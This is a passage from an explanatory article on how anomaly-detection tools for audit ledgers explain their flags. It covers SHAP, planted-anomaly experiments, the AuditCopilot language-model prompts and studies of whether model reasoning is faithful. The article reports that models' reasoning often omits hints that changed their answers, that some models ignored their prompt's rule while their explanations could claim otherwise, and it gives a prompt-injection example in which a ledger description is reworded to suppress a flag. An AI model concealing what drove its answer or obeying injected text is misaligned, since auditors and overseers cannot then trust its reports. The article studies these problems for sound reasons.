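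The explanation here was also quite different from a SHAP table. It gave reasons about the world that an experienced manager could dispute, and the manager would find much less to dispute in a SHAP entry such as "posting time, 0.35".

More detailed explanations may not help if auditors discount AI for other reasons. The University of Illinois's Gies College of Business (2026) describes two recent experiments in which auditors who felt that AI threatened the adequacy of their own skills defensively discounted good advice that drew on AI. Yamoah (2026), one of the researchers, argues that a threat to professional identity explains the behaviour of experienced auditors better than fear of technology or a reasonable reaction to immature tools. The team tested whether a short self-affirmation exercise, which addresses the auditor's reaction without changing the tool, would help.

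In a study by Benjamin Commerford and Jenny Ulla, reported by Gies College of Business (2025), auditors' reliance on an algorithm's estimates depended partly on how the firm described the algorithm's ability to adapt.

### When reviewers trust the tool too much

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, measured overreliance more directly than the Feedzai studies did. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. They then showed participants an AI's advice, which they had deliberately made wrong half the time, and recorded whether participants changed their first answer. About half the participants also saw a SHAP explanation.

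Over the twelve tasks, participants abandoned a correct answer to follow wrong advice about once on average, and corrected a wrong answer after correct advice only 0.6 times.

Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but people who found it more transparent made more wrong changes overall. They tended to trust its competence more and to see it as more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with following wrong advice. When the researchers controlled for trust and responsibility, however, people who found the AI more transparent were more likely to resist wrong advice.

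The evidence that explanations caused the mistakes is weaker. The researchers assigned explanations at random but could not do the same for trust or a sense of responsibility. The simple correlation between seeing an explanation and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, which could easily have arisen by chance in a group of 200. The task was also low-stakes, and Matschak and colleagues name financial auditing as a setting where others should repeat the study.

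People can trust an explanation just because it is well written. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that could overrule a fraud classifier and give its reasons. The agent's reasons were coherent, but they led to misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. The paper recommends measuring reliance on a model's output separately from reliance on its explanation.

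Auditors can make the same kind of mistake. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors' impression of a tool's sophistication could bias their judgement. This halo effect, as the researchers call it, had no impact when a supervisor had expressed concern that auditors were paying too little attention to signs of misstatement.

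Li, Brazel and colleagues (2025), in *Inheriting versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, ran another experiment on how auditors respond when a data test raises a red flag for fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test acted less sceptically than those who had developed it, apparently because they felt less ownership of it. This would affect most users of a tool like the one in the FRC's journal example, because a central team builds it for the whole firm.

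An explanation helped auditors in one study. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, auditors who learned how the test was developed acted with much more scepticism than those who received little explanation, though with less than the developers. The explanation covered the whole test, so a firm could provide it once, in training, without producing an attribution for each flag.

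An auditor can overrely on a tool and unduly discount its flags in the same audit. They might set aside a flag on the £480,000 entry because the finance chief has a plausible story, then assume the rest of the ledger is sound because the tool did not flag it. Both choices avoid extra work and an argument with the client. A general instruction to trust the tool more, or less, would correct one of these errors and make the other worse.

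Matschak and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation, and to justify any change afterwards. For the £480,000 entry, the auditor could write down which documents would settle the question before opening the SHAP table. This seems sensible for important entries, but the researchers did not test it.

### Benefits that accuracy does not measure

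One reasonable objection to all these experiments is that explanations have other uses. In the FRC's example with the wrongly described card fees, the tool flagged five correct entries, and the stated reason led the team to 95 wrong ones. An experiment that scored only the decisions on the flagged entries would have shown no benefit from the explanation, because the team would have cleared those five correctly without it.

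*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) provides experimental evidence that explanations can expose a fault in a model. Participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of who would fail to repay. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. Measured by profit alone, this would count as worse performance.

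People don't always want to know about such faults. Chan found that when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. An audit team under pressure to clear flags quickly might do the same, so a firm that wants explanations to reveal faults in its tool should make someone responsible for reading them. In a separate experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations told them something new and made their decisions more accurate.

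Explanations can also help document why an auditor chose a particular check. This record is useful even if explanations don't improve decisions, but a wrong reason in the file could mislead the next reviewer as well as the first.

Reading explanations takes little time in an audit. In the realistic fraud experiment, explanations added between 6 and 16 seconds to each decision. That is a lot for a company that reviews thousands of payments a day, but an auditor with 100 flagged entries would spend less than half an hour extra.

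Reviewers may still get more from the evidence itself than from explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with help from an AI. They overwhelmingly rated the evidence as most useful, regardless of whether they also saw an explanation or whether the AI was right. Workers who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, and the others tended to use the evidence.

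To test whether explanations help auditors, researchers would need to let the auditors request documents. They could give two groups a ledger with planted misstatements, provide explanations to only one group, and count how many misstatements each group found in the same time. They could also record how often auditors stopped too early because of an explanation. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on a related question, whether automating work with generative AI makes auditors less motivated and their later judgements worse.

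## What explanations of flagged entries do not show

The experiments with reviewers measured decisions about cases they had already been shown. In an audit, reviewers never see most of the ledger. An explanation for the £480,000 entry covers why it ranked near the top. It gives no information about lower-ranked entries, or about whether the whole list is skewed towards one kind of problem.

Researchers can study this only if they know where the anomalies are and what kind each one is. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald and colleagues knew both because they planted the anomalies themselves.

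### Five kinds of anomaly in one ledger

They altered 1.5% of the postings in each of their four client ledgers. Each altered posting kept its other real values. In the largest ledger, they planted:

- 1,680 extreme amounts
- 840 extreme payment periods
- 336 postings to an account that appears nowhere else in the ledger
- 336 postings with a contra account (the account on the other side of the posting) that appears nowhere else
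- 1,008 pairs of accounts that never occur together, although each account is in use.

Nine detectors then ranked every posting without labels showing which ones the researchers had altered. The researchers looked at the first 100 in each ranking and repeated the test five times with different postings altered.

Three of the detectors score a posting by how badly it fits patterns learned from the ledger. They are an autoencoder, a variant of it, and principal component analysis, an older statistical method that reduces data to its main patterns. On the largest ledger, the three averaged 98 hits in their first 100 postings. About 96 of those hits were postings to never-used accounts, although the other four kinds of anomaly made up 3,864 of the 4,200 planted there.

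Gronewald and colleagues did not generate explanations, but good ones would have correctly put the account at the top of the table of SHAP shares for about 96 postings. An auditor could have defended each flag to the client and still have left almost every extreme amount unexamined.

Explanations could still help if the auditor counts how many flags share each main reason. When 96 out of 100 flags have the same main reason, the list clearly covers a narrow range of problems. But the count cannot show whether the ledger has no other problems or the detector is bad at finding them.

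### How the encoding of accounts narrowed the list

The list was narrow partly because the researchers encoded each account as its own column, as in the autoencoder described earlier. A planted account number occurs in only one posting, so its column contains a single 1 and the rest zeros. Nothing else in the ledger helps a detector predict that 1, so the posting gets a very high score.

The largest ledger has only 24 accounts but 12,359 contra accounts, and a column for each would have made the data enormous. The researchers instead gave columns to the 20 most common contra accounts and added one column for how often each contra account occurs. A previously unused contra account therefore appears only as a low frequency. No detector found more than 15% of the postings with such accounts in its first 100 entries on any of the four ledgers, although 100 reviews would have been enough to find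 them all on the three smaller ledgers.

Suppose someone records false revenue against a newly created customer account. An auditor would find the posting equally suspicious whether the export lists the new account in the account field or the contra account field, but these three detectors will probably rank it near the top in the first case and probably miss it in the second.

Another autoencoder in the study learned a short numerical code for each account instead of using columns. On the three smaller ledgers, it found at most 20% of the never-used accounts, while the other three detectors found all of them. Preparing the data differently can therefore create or remove a blind spot, and the explanation of a flag does not show this. A tool can correctly give "account" as the reason for flagging a posting even if it cannot recognise a new contra account.

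### Counting kinds as well as hits

Developers usually judge a ranked list by its precision, the share of reviewed items that are anomalies. Precision does not distinguish between kinds of anomaly, so Gronewald and colleagues added other measures. One is type coverage, the number of kinds that appear at least once in the list. It is easy to understand but crude, because one example of a kind counts as much as fifty.

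Their main new measure, fair-share type recall (FSR), gives credit for each kind only up to a cap. To set the caps, they divide the review budget equally among the kinds. If a kind has fewer anomalies than its share, the unused reviews go to the others. For a budget of *k* reviews:

$$\text{FSR@}k = \sum_{t} w_t \, \frac{\min(f_t,\, c_t)}{c_t}$$

Here *f* is the number of anomalies of kind *t* on the list, *c* is the cap for that kind, and *w* is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

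Take an invented ledger with 20 extreme amounts and 4 never-used accounts, and an auditor who has time for 10 reviews. An equal split would allow 5 reviews for each kind. There are only 4 never-used accounts, so the spare review goes to the extreme amounts, and the caps are 6 and 4. With equal weights, three possible lists score as follows:

| The 10 reviewed entries | Precision | Type coverage | FSR |
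|---|---|---|---|
| 10 extreme amounts | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 extreme amounts, 3 never-used accounts, 4 harmless entries | 0.6 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 6 extreme amounts, 4 never-used accounts | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |

The list of ten extreme amounts reaches one cap and has no hits that count toward the other, so it scores ½ × 6/6 + ½ × 0/4 = 0.5. The mixed list, which includes harmless entries, scores ½ × 3/6 + ½ × 3/4 = 0.625, although it has four fewer hits.

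On the largest client ledger, each of the five kinds has a cap of 20. The three detectors with 98 hits scored at most 0.226. A detector that measures how far a posting lies from similar ones had 34 hits but scored at least 0.284.

This reversal depends on the choice of measure. A plain average of the share found of each kind would have kept the three detectors ahead, because each hit counts for more in a small kind, and never-used accounts were among the smallest kinds. The result also depends on the weights. When the researchers doubled the weight of never-used accounts, the results no longer showed which detector was better. An audit team with good reason to worry about new accounts might reasonably prefer the narrow list. The scores are also averages over five runs, so the distance-based detector may have found fewer kinds in any single run than its score suggests.

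On the smallest ledger, the ranking changed in the opposite direction. The distance-based detector had the most hits (40), including every extreme amount and every extreme payment period, but it found hardly any of the four never-used accounts. The autoencoder variant had 39 hits and found all four. No detector was best for every kind of anomaly, which supports using more than one, though the researchers did not test combinations.

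### Rare entries that were harmless

The study also used a public artificial ledger of 102,429 journal entries with 850 anomalies of eight kinds, including weekend postings, delayed entries, payments through a "shadow" bank account, and payments that settle an unrelated transaction. The researchers kept the full rankings for this ledger, so they could work out how far an auditor would have to read to see at least one example of each kind.

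| Detector | Hits in first 1,000 entries | Kinds in first 1,000 | Entries read before all eight kinds appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to similar entries | 215 | 6 | 4,641 |
| Rarity of each field's value | 67 | 7 | 1,386 |
| Principal component analysis | 101 | 5 | 5,529 |
| Model trained on the correct answers | 672 | 7 | 4,900 |

Of the four detectors, the one that scores how rare each field's value is had the fewest hits but found all eight kinds soonest. An auditor who stopped after 250 entries would have seen only two of those kinds.

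For five of the nine detectors, 96 to 99 of the first 100 entries in the run the researchers examined were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as wages, rent and utilities. "Rare account" would be a faithful explanation for most of these flags, but it also applies to legitimate entries such as the annual rent, so it does not show that an entry is suspicious. Accurate explanations cannot make a list like this useful, although they might help an auditor quickly recognise what is wrong with it.

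Nearly every detector found payments that settle an unrelated transaction last, or almost last, among the kinds of entry it was meant to catch. Each payment looks ordinary by itself, and the clue is that it doesn't match the entry it refers to. Without that comparison, even the model trained on the correct answers found none of the 20 in its first 1,000 entries. When the researchers compared the user, text and amount of each payment with those of the entry it referred to, all 20 appeared in the first 1,000.

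### What a tool learns from its reviewers

An obvious remedy is to let the tool learn from the auditors who review its flags. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection (2017)* describes a detector that adjusts its scores after each response from an analyst. It sometimes found twice as many true anomalies as the same kind of detector without feedback, but that count doesn't show whether it found any new kinds of anomalies.

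Gronewald and colleagues tested this on the public ledger. An autoencoder ranked the entries, and a simulated auditor reviewed the top 25 and learned for certain which were anomalies. The researchers then used these answers to retrain the model, which pulled unreviewed entries and those found harmless towards a common centre and pushed confirmed anomalies away from it. The auditor next reviewed the 25 entries furthest from the centre, and the cycle repeated until the auditor had reviewed 100.

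Feedback raised the average number of anomalies found from 40.0 to 68.3 but barely increased the number of kinds. A control model, retrained in the same way but without the auditor's answers, found an average of 40.3 anomalies of 3.3 kinds, compared with 3.0 kinds when the model had the answers. The answers therefore added about 28 anomalies but did not increase the number of kinds. In one of the three runs, 60 of the 71 anomalies found with feedback were shadow bank account entries. In another, feedback reduced the number of unusually high amounts on the list from 46 to 9, as shadow bank account entries took their place. No run with feedback found any weekend postings or delayed entries.

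This makes sense because the auditor could label only entries the model had already ranked highly. The model learned to find more anomalies like the confirmed ones, and it learned nothing from entries that nobody reviewed. This result comes from three runs on one artificial ledger, so feedback may still help find new kinds of anomalies on other ledgers. Feedback also produced more hits than the original ranking on the client ledgers, but the researchers had not recorded what kinds they were.

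A real auditor would also be slower and less reliable than the simulated one. Settling the £480,000 entry could take days of correspondence with a customer, and a wrong answer would go into the training data too. A firm could set aside part of each round for kinds of entry that nobody has reviewed yet. It would probably get fewer hits per round but have a better chance of noticing something new.

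### How far to trust planted anomalies

The researchers choose what to plant, and their choices can make a detector look better or worse than it would be in an audit.

With the never-used accounts, for example, each altered posting got its own new account number. Someone who set up a false account to hide money would more likely use it repeatedly, which would make it look less unusual. The shadow bank account in the public ledger, which has 60 entries, is closer to this. The three detectors that did well on never-used accounts also found all 60, but almost none of them in the first 100 entries. The ledgers differ in other ways, so repetition may not be the only reason.

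Planting anomalies can also favour rules. In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald and colleagues planted 573 anomalies in an artificial ledger, and four simple rules caught every one because all the anomalies had been placed among entries that the rules already selected. The rules also flagged 10,019 harmless entries. The researchers acknowledge that people often design fraudulent entries to resemble regular ones, which is hard to imitate by changing a user or an account at random.

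Real client ledgers contain genuine anomalies, but the researchers had labels only for the ones they had planted. A genuine anomaly that a detector flagged therefore counted as a false positive, so true precision may be higher than reported. The public ledger avoids this problem, but its entries are artificial and it comes from the lead researcher's own group, so it does not provide independent confirmation.

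These experiments are good evidence that a list can have many hits and still have serious blind spots. They are much weaker evidence about which blind spots a particular firm's tool has, or how much money is at stake. To find out, a firm would have to test its own tool with anomalies that resemble the frauds and errors it is worried about.

### A record for the whole list

The PCAOB already required auditors to consider the entries they did not select before its 2024 amendments, which only restate the duty, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). The amendments do not prescribe a record of what a tool misses, but the experiments suggest what such a record could usefully include.

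It could start with the kinds of anomaly the firm tested the tool on, and how many of each the tool found within a realistic review budget. For the largest client ledger, "Finds postings to new accounts; rarely finds extreme amounts, payment periods, new contra accounts or unusual pairs in the first 100" would be a much more helpful summary than "98% precision". The team could then name another test for each gap. Sorting by amount would find extreme amounts in seconds, and a comparison with last year's ledger would find new contra accounts.

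Grouping flags by kind also matters if the team follows up only some of them. The IAASB staff guidance allows auditors to test a sample of exceptions if it is a reasonable basis for conclusions about all of them, and suggests dividing a mixed set into similar groups first. If 98 of 100 flags are postings to new accounts and two are extreme amounts, a random sample of ten has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of the extreme amounts. If the team sorts the flags by their main reason before sampling, it can test both.

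Some blind spots come from the data rather than the model. The IAASB guidance notes that a tool may run on every recorded item and still not test whether the records are complete. If a company never enters a supplier's invoice, there is no row to flag. Someone may also have "cleansed" the data by removing records that looked erroneous, and those could be the ones an auditor should see. The guidance therefore states that running a tool on an entire population does not remove the risk of undetected misstatements, including small ones that are material together.

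The record should also include the threshold and the number of entries just below it. In the FRC's journal example, the combined tool usually flagged about as many entries as the firm's previous method, or fewer, though the FRC adds that this was not an aim. A shorter list may contain fewer false alarms or miss more anomalies, and readers cannot tell which from its length alone. If the £480,000 entry ranks 90th and the team stops at 100, a reader may want to know whether entry 101 was nearly as unusual.

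Finally, the team could test a sample of entries that the tool did not flag, which could reveal with little work that it was missing many anomalies. After the 98 hits on the largest client ledger, 4,102 planted anomalies remained among 279,875 unflagged postings, or about 1.5%. A random sample of 200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

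The same random sample would be a poor way to find something rare. It would have only about a 21% chance of including one of the 336 never-used contra accounts, and less than one chance in a thousand of including any particular false sale. A random sample can reveal a widespread problem, but it cannot show that the rest of the ledger is free of fraud or error. To look for a single large fraud, the team would do better to choose unflagged entries deliberately, such as large manual credits to revenue near the year end, and check them against contracts and delivery records.

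## When a language model writes the reason for a flag

A language model can decide whether to flag an entry and write a sentence giving the reason for the flag. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) used language models for both tasks.

### How AuditCopilot works

The researchers did not train the models. They wrote a prompt and sent it to a model along with one ledger record at a time. For a real company's anonymised ledger, the prompt contained:

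- an instruction to act as an expert auditor and flag only clear anomalies
- seven things to look for, such as large round amounts and users with few entries who handle large sums
- statistics on the whole ledger, including the median amount and the 99th percentile
- the record, with fields such as its date, user, amount, accounts and description
- the number of transactions by the same user, and where the amount ranked in the ledger
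- the verdict and score of an Isolation Forest, a conventional anomaly detector that looks for records it can easily separate from the rest by splitting the data at random.

The model had to reply in JSON, a text format that other software can read. One field, "anomaly", held a 1 or a 0, and the other held an explanation. The model had to explain every 0 as well as every 1.

For the £480,000 entry, the reply might contain a 1 and the explanation "Large round amount credited to revenue at 23:47 on 31 December, with no meaningful description." This is much easier to read than a table of Shapley values.

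The researchers also used an artificial ledger, with a simpler prompt. They told the model to flag any entry that had triggered at least two rule-based tests for features such as weekend postings.

### What it detected

Each test used 5,000 records. The table shows how many labelled anomalies some of the detectors found and how many other records they flagged.

| Detector | Artificial ledger: found, of 50 | Artificial ledger: false alarms | Company ledger: found, of 329 | Company ledger: false alarms |
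|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tests | 50 | 942 | – | – |
| Isolation Forest | 50 | 169 | 315 | 719 |
| Mistral-8B | 48 | 12 | 295 | 468 |
| Gemma-7B | 50 | 68 | 256 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 78 | 282 | 1,369 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | – | – |

The best language model on each ledger raised far fewer false alarms than the Isolation Forest. But a different model was best on each ledger, and on the company ledger Gemma-7B missed 73 anomalies, compared with 14 for the Isolation Forest.

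These results are weaker evidence about fraud than they look. Nobody knew which of the company's records were wrong, so the researchers used rule-based tests to label them. Any fraud that a model found but the rules missed would have counted as a false alarm.

A spreadsheet formula could do the task on the artificial ledger. If every model had applied the two-test rule in the same way, they would all have flagged the same entries. But their false alarms ranged from 12 to 711, so at least some of them were not following the rule in their prompt. A model that didn't follow the rule could still write "two tests triggered" as its explanation.

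### Three ways to judge a written reason

Kadir and colleagues call the explanations rich and interpretable, but they report no test of them. The paper contains no ratings by auditors, no comparison of the explanations with the records, and no sample explanation. They report that adding ledger statistics to the prompt reduced hallucinations, but give no figure. They acknowledge that even explanations auditors find useful may not faithfully reflect how the models decide.

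In one of their experiments, removing the Isolation Forest's verdict from the prompt raised Gemma-7B's false alarms on the company ledger from 32 to 1,973. (The counts for that run add up to 5,300 records instead of 5,000, so the exact figure is doubtful.) False alarms fell for Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2B. The verdict seems to have strongly influenced at least one model, so an explanation that leaves it out would be missing something important.

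Suppose the language model gives the £480,000 entry a 1 when the prompt includes the Isolation Forest's verdict and a 0 when it doesn't. The Isolation Forest may have picked out the entry because of an unusual tax code. The language model's explanation about the round amount and the late hour would still be correct, and any auditor would recognise the concern, but those details were not enough to produce the flag.

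A written reason can therefore be accurate about the record, plausible as an audit concern, and faithful to what produced the flag, and it can have any of these properties without the others. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws a similar line between faithful explanations, which reflect the model's state, and plausible ones, which need only sound reasonable. Here are three possible reasons for the same flag:

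| Reason | Accurate? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Posted at 23:47 on the last day of the year" | Yes | Yes | No, if the flag depended on the Isolation Forest |
| "This user has posted only three entries", when the user has posted 300 | No | Yes | Possibly, if the model misread the number |
| "The Isolation Forest marked this entry as anomalous" | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |

The faithful reason is the least persuasive of the three, so an auditor who chose a tool by how convincing its explanations sounded would probably choose the wrong one.

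AuditCopilot outputs its verdict, a 1 or 0, before its explanation, which is another reason for caution. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict, though it may still describe what did. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model has no special information about how it reached an answer, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer.

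### Planting a hint

Some models write a chain of thought before they answer, so it can influence the answer. The FRC suggests that audit tools could show this text to auditors. Researchers have tested whether it also reveals what else influenced the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that features planted in a prompt, such as a suggested answer, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. The same year, Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning itself, for example by inserting a mistake, to see whether the answer changed. The models in these early tests were much weaker than current ones. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

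Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One kind of hint is a tag that looks like the question's answer key, and another is the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
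4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these, though the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate also depended on the type of hint. It was only 35.5% when the hint was a supposed earlier answer by the same model, but 79.4% when the hint was information from a break-in to the answer database.

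These percentages depend on how the test is designed and scored. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its 2025 result, and Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%. The experiments show that reasoning often leaves out something that changed the answer, but they don't show how often an audit tool's reasoning would do this.

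The Isolation Forest's verdict in AuditCopilot's prompt resembles the answer-key tag, which a model acknowledged in its reasoning 69.9% of the time. The main difference is that the verdict is legitimate evidence and the tag was a trap, so a model might mention the verdict more readily. Nobody has tested this with AuditCopilot.

An auditor who uses AuditCopilot sees only a short explanation, not a long chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used the same experiment to compare the models' reasoning with the answers they showed to users. Words related to the hint appeared in both texts in 32.4% of cases, only in the reasoning in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 visible answers.

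Keyword matching is rough, and longer texts are more likely to contain a keyword. The prompt also asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it, so a short answer that doesn't mention the hint is less misleading than an explanation that omits it. Even so, a firm that wants to know what influenced a flag should keep any reasoning text the model produces as well as the explanation.

### When the influence comes from a document

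In those experiments, the hint was part of the question. An audit tool may instead find text that influences it in an email or a ledger description. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions where the material revealed a preference, such as a person's political views. They put this information either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how a model receives a file it has looked up. They also varied whether the text summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

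They then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. For all 15 models, the reasoning recorded such a decision less often when the information came from a tool, and also when it came from raw material.

The same thing could happen in an audit. If a tool looked up the engagement team's emails and found complaints about too many flags, it might flag fewer entries without recording why. This is a reasonable worry, but the experiment didn't test it, because it used opinions and scenarios rather than ledgers.

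Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. The instruction narrowed the gap in openness between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about information in the user's message. Prompting an audit tool to explain all its influences therefore does not guarantee that it will.

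In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. They also found that OpenAI's own results suggest its GPT-6 Astra is less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios.

### Evidence that explanations are informative

A hint test looks for failures, so it can make explanations seem less informative than they are. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model flags the £480,000 entry and gives the late hour as the reason, a reader should expect the model to be less likely to flag the same entry at noon.

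They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, mostly rows from tables about patients, employees and bank customers. Other language models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

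If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, so each model's explanations contained some useful information about how it decided.

About nine-tenths of the gain came from information that didn't require any insight into the particular model. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is evidence that models have some special information about their own decisions.

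In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was worse than useless because it led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. A reader can't identify these explanations by their tone, and the average gain is little help to an auditor who has to defend one particular flag.

Two studies of financial data are less encouraging. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small models whether each feature of a company, loan or licence would raise, lower or not affect their prediction. They compared the replies with SHAP values for the models' actual predictions. The best model agreed with SHAP on 57% of features, compared with 33% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that the models were judging features by their names. If so, a model might give a "manual adjustment" marker as the reason for a flag because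 the phrase sounds suspicious, whatever effect the marker had on its prediction.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' descriptions of how two features affected loan decisions often matched the measured effects. The clearest exception was a model that described high debt relative to income as a bad sign, while SHAP indicated that high values raised its estimate of the borrower's chance of repaying. The comparison is limited because the models predicted poorly and answered a general question about each feature instead of explaining a particular prediction.

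A larger model may explain itself better, which matters because most of AuditCopilot's models were small. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to name a change to the input that would reverse their own prediction. Each doubling in size raised the share of changes that worked by about 12 percentage points. But Young found no clear link between a model's size and whether it acknowledged hints, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. A firm would still need to test the model it plans to use.

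### Checking the reason against the ledger

A practical auditor could reply that it doesn't matter where a reason came from. If the explanation mentions a £480,000 credit to revenue at 23:47, the auditor can check the ledger. If the details are right, they are worth investigating, whether or not they caused the flag.

Auditors can check a reason's claims about the record against the ledger. The ledger shows the date, amount, accounts and description, and a simple query shows whether the user rarely posts entries or whether the amount is above the 99th percentile. If the team will test the entry anyway, an unfaithful reason, like a mistaken feature attribution, mostly wastes time.

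The ledger can't confirm a reason that describes how the model weighed an entry, such as "The timing mattered more than the amount." The team can test that claim only by rerunning the entry with a different hour, and then with a different amount. It is more useful to ask the model which change would remove the flag, because the team can make that change and see whether the flag disappears.

Checking each statement also can't reveal what the explanation leaves out. It might omit the Isolation Forest's result, or the influence of the entry's own description, which a language model reads as text and may act on. Someone who wanted to hide the £480,000 entry could replace "adj" with "Routine year-end correction, already cleared by external audit". If this led the model to return a 0, the explanation might mention only that the accounts were ordinary, which would be true but would omit the description's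 influence. Kadir and colleagues list this kind of manipulation, called prompt injection, among the risks.

Claims about why the tool did not flag other entries are the hardest to check. AuditCopilot's model receives one record at a time, along with statistics on the rest, so it never compares the £480,000 entry with another individual entry. If an auditor asks why it flagged this entry and not the one below, any comparison of the two in its answer is new text, not a record of an earlier comparison.

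The tool writes a reason for each record it passes, but these reasons can be falsely reassuring. On the company ledger, Gemma-7B passed 73 records that the rules had labelled as anomalies, and the output format required an explanation for each. If the manager had split the false revenue into forty entries of £12,000, the reason "amount within the normal range" would be true of all forty. The experiment without the Isolation Forest also suggests that the forest's verdict had kept Gemma-7B from flagging well over a thousand records, so the model's reasons for passing a record may be the least reliable ones it writes.

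### Running the same entry again

A language model's verdict and reason can both change when it is run again on the same entry, whereas a conventional detector with fixed settings will normally give the same score. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that this variation makes faithfulness harder to test, because a model that gives two answers to the same input has no single decision to explain.

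Some of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero turns this off, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes why the output can still vary. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how they round numbers. If two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. A provider may also update the model without changing its name.

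High average accuracy can hide inconsistent answers. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated multiple-choice tests ten times and found that models with almost the same overall accuracy differed greatly in how consistently they answered a given question. Suppose two tools each get 90 out of 100 entries right on every run, but one always gets the same ten wrong while the other gets a different ten wrong each time. Their accuracy scores would be the same, but a second auditor could reliably reproduce a particular flag only with the first tool.

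If a tool flags the £480,000 entry in 80% of runs, two independent runs will give the same result for it 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kadir and colleagues do not report how often AuditCopilot's verdicts or explanations changed on repeated runs, though they warn that small changes in wording or sampling can shift the results.

A change in the reason is harder to interpret than a change in the verdict. If the model gives the hour as the reason in one run and the round amount in the next, both may have contributed, and each explanation may be incomplete. Both reasons may also be plausible but wrong, because the flag depended on the Isolation Forest. Getting the same reason ten times doesn't prove that it is faithful either, because a model can leave out the same factor every time. Testing the effect of changing one input also takes enough runs to tell a real effect from ordinary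 variation.

The team should therefore save the original reply as soon as it runs the tool, together with the full prompt, including the ledger statistics and the Isolation Forest's result. It may not be able to recreate them later, and asking the model months afterwards why it flagged the entry would produce a new explanation, possibly from a different version of the model. If the team runs an entry several times, it should decide beforehand how many runs to make and how many must return a 1 for the entry to count as flagged. Otherwise someone could keep running the tool until it returned a 0 with a reassuring explanation, and file only that reply.

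## Linking each finding to its source records

An auditor can check the reason for a flag more easily if it cites the records behind it, but language models can get citations wrong. In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the accounting firm Deloitte on the IT system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients. Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) describes references in the report to research that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

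In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte explained that its team had used generative AI shortly before issuing the report. The team gave the AI a full source list and draft citations, and asked it to complete and format them. The team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output but missed some errors. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised for not following appropriate review and oversight processes.

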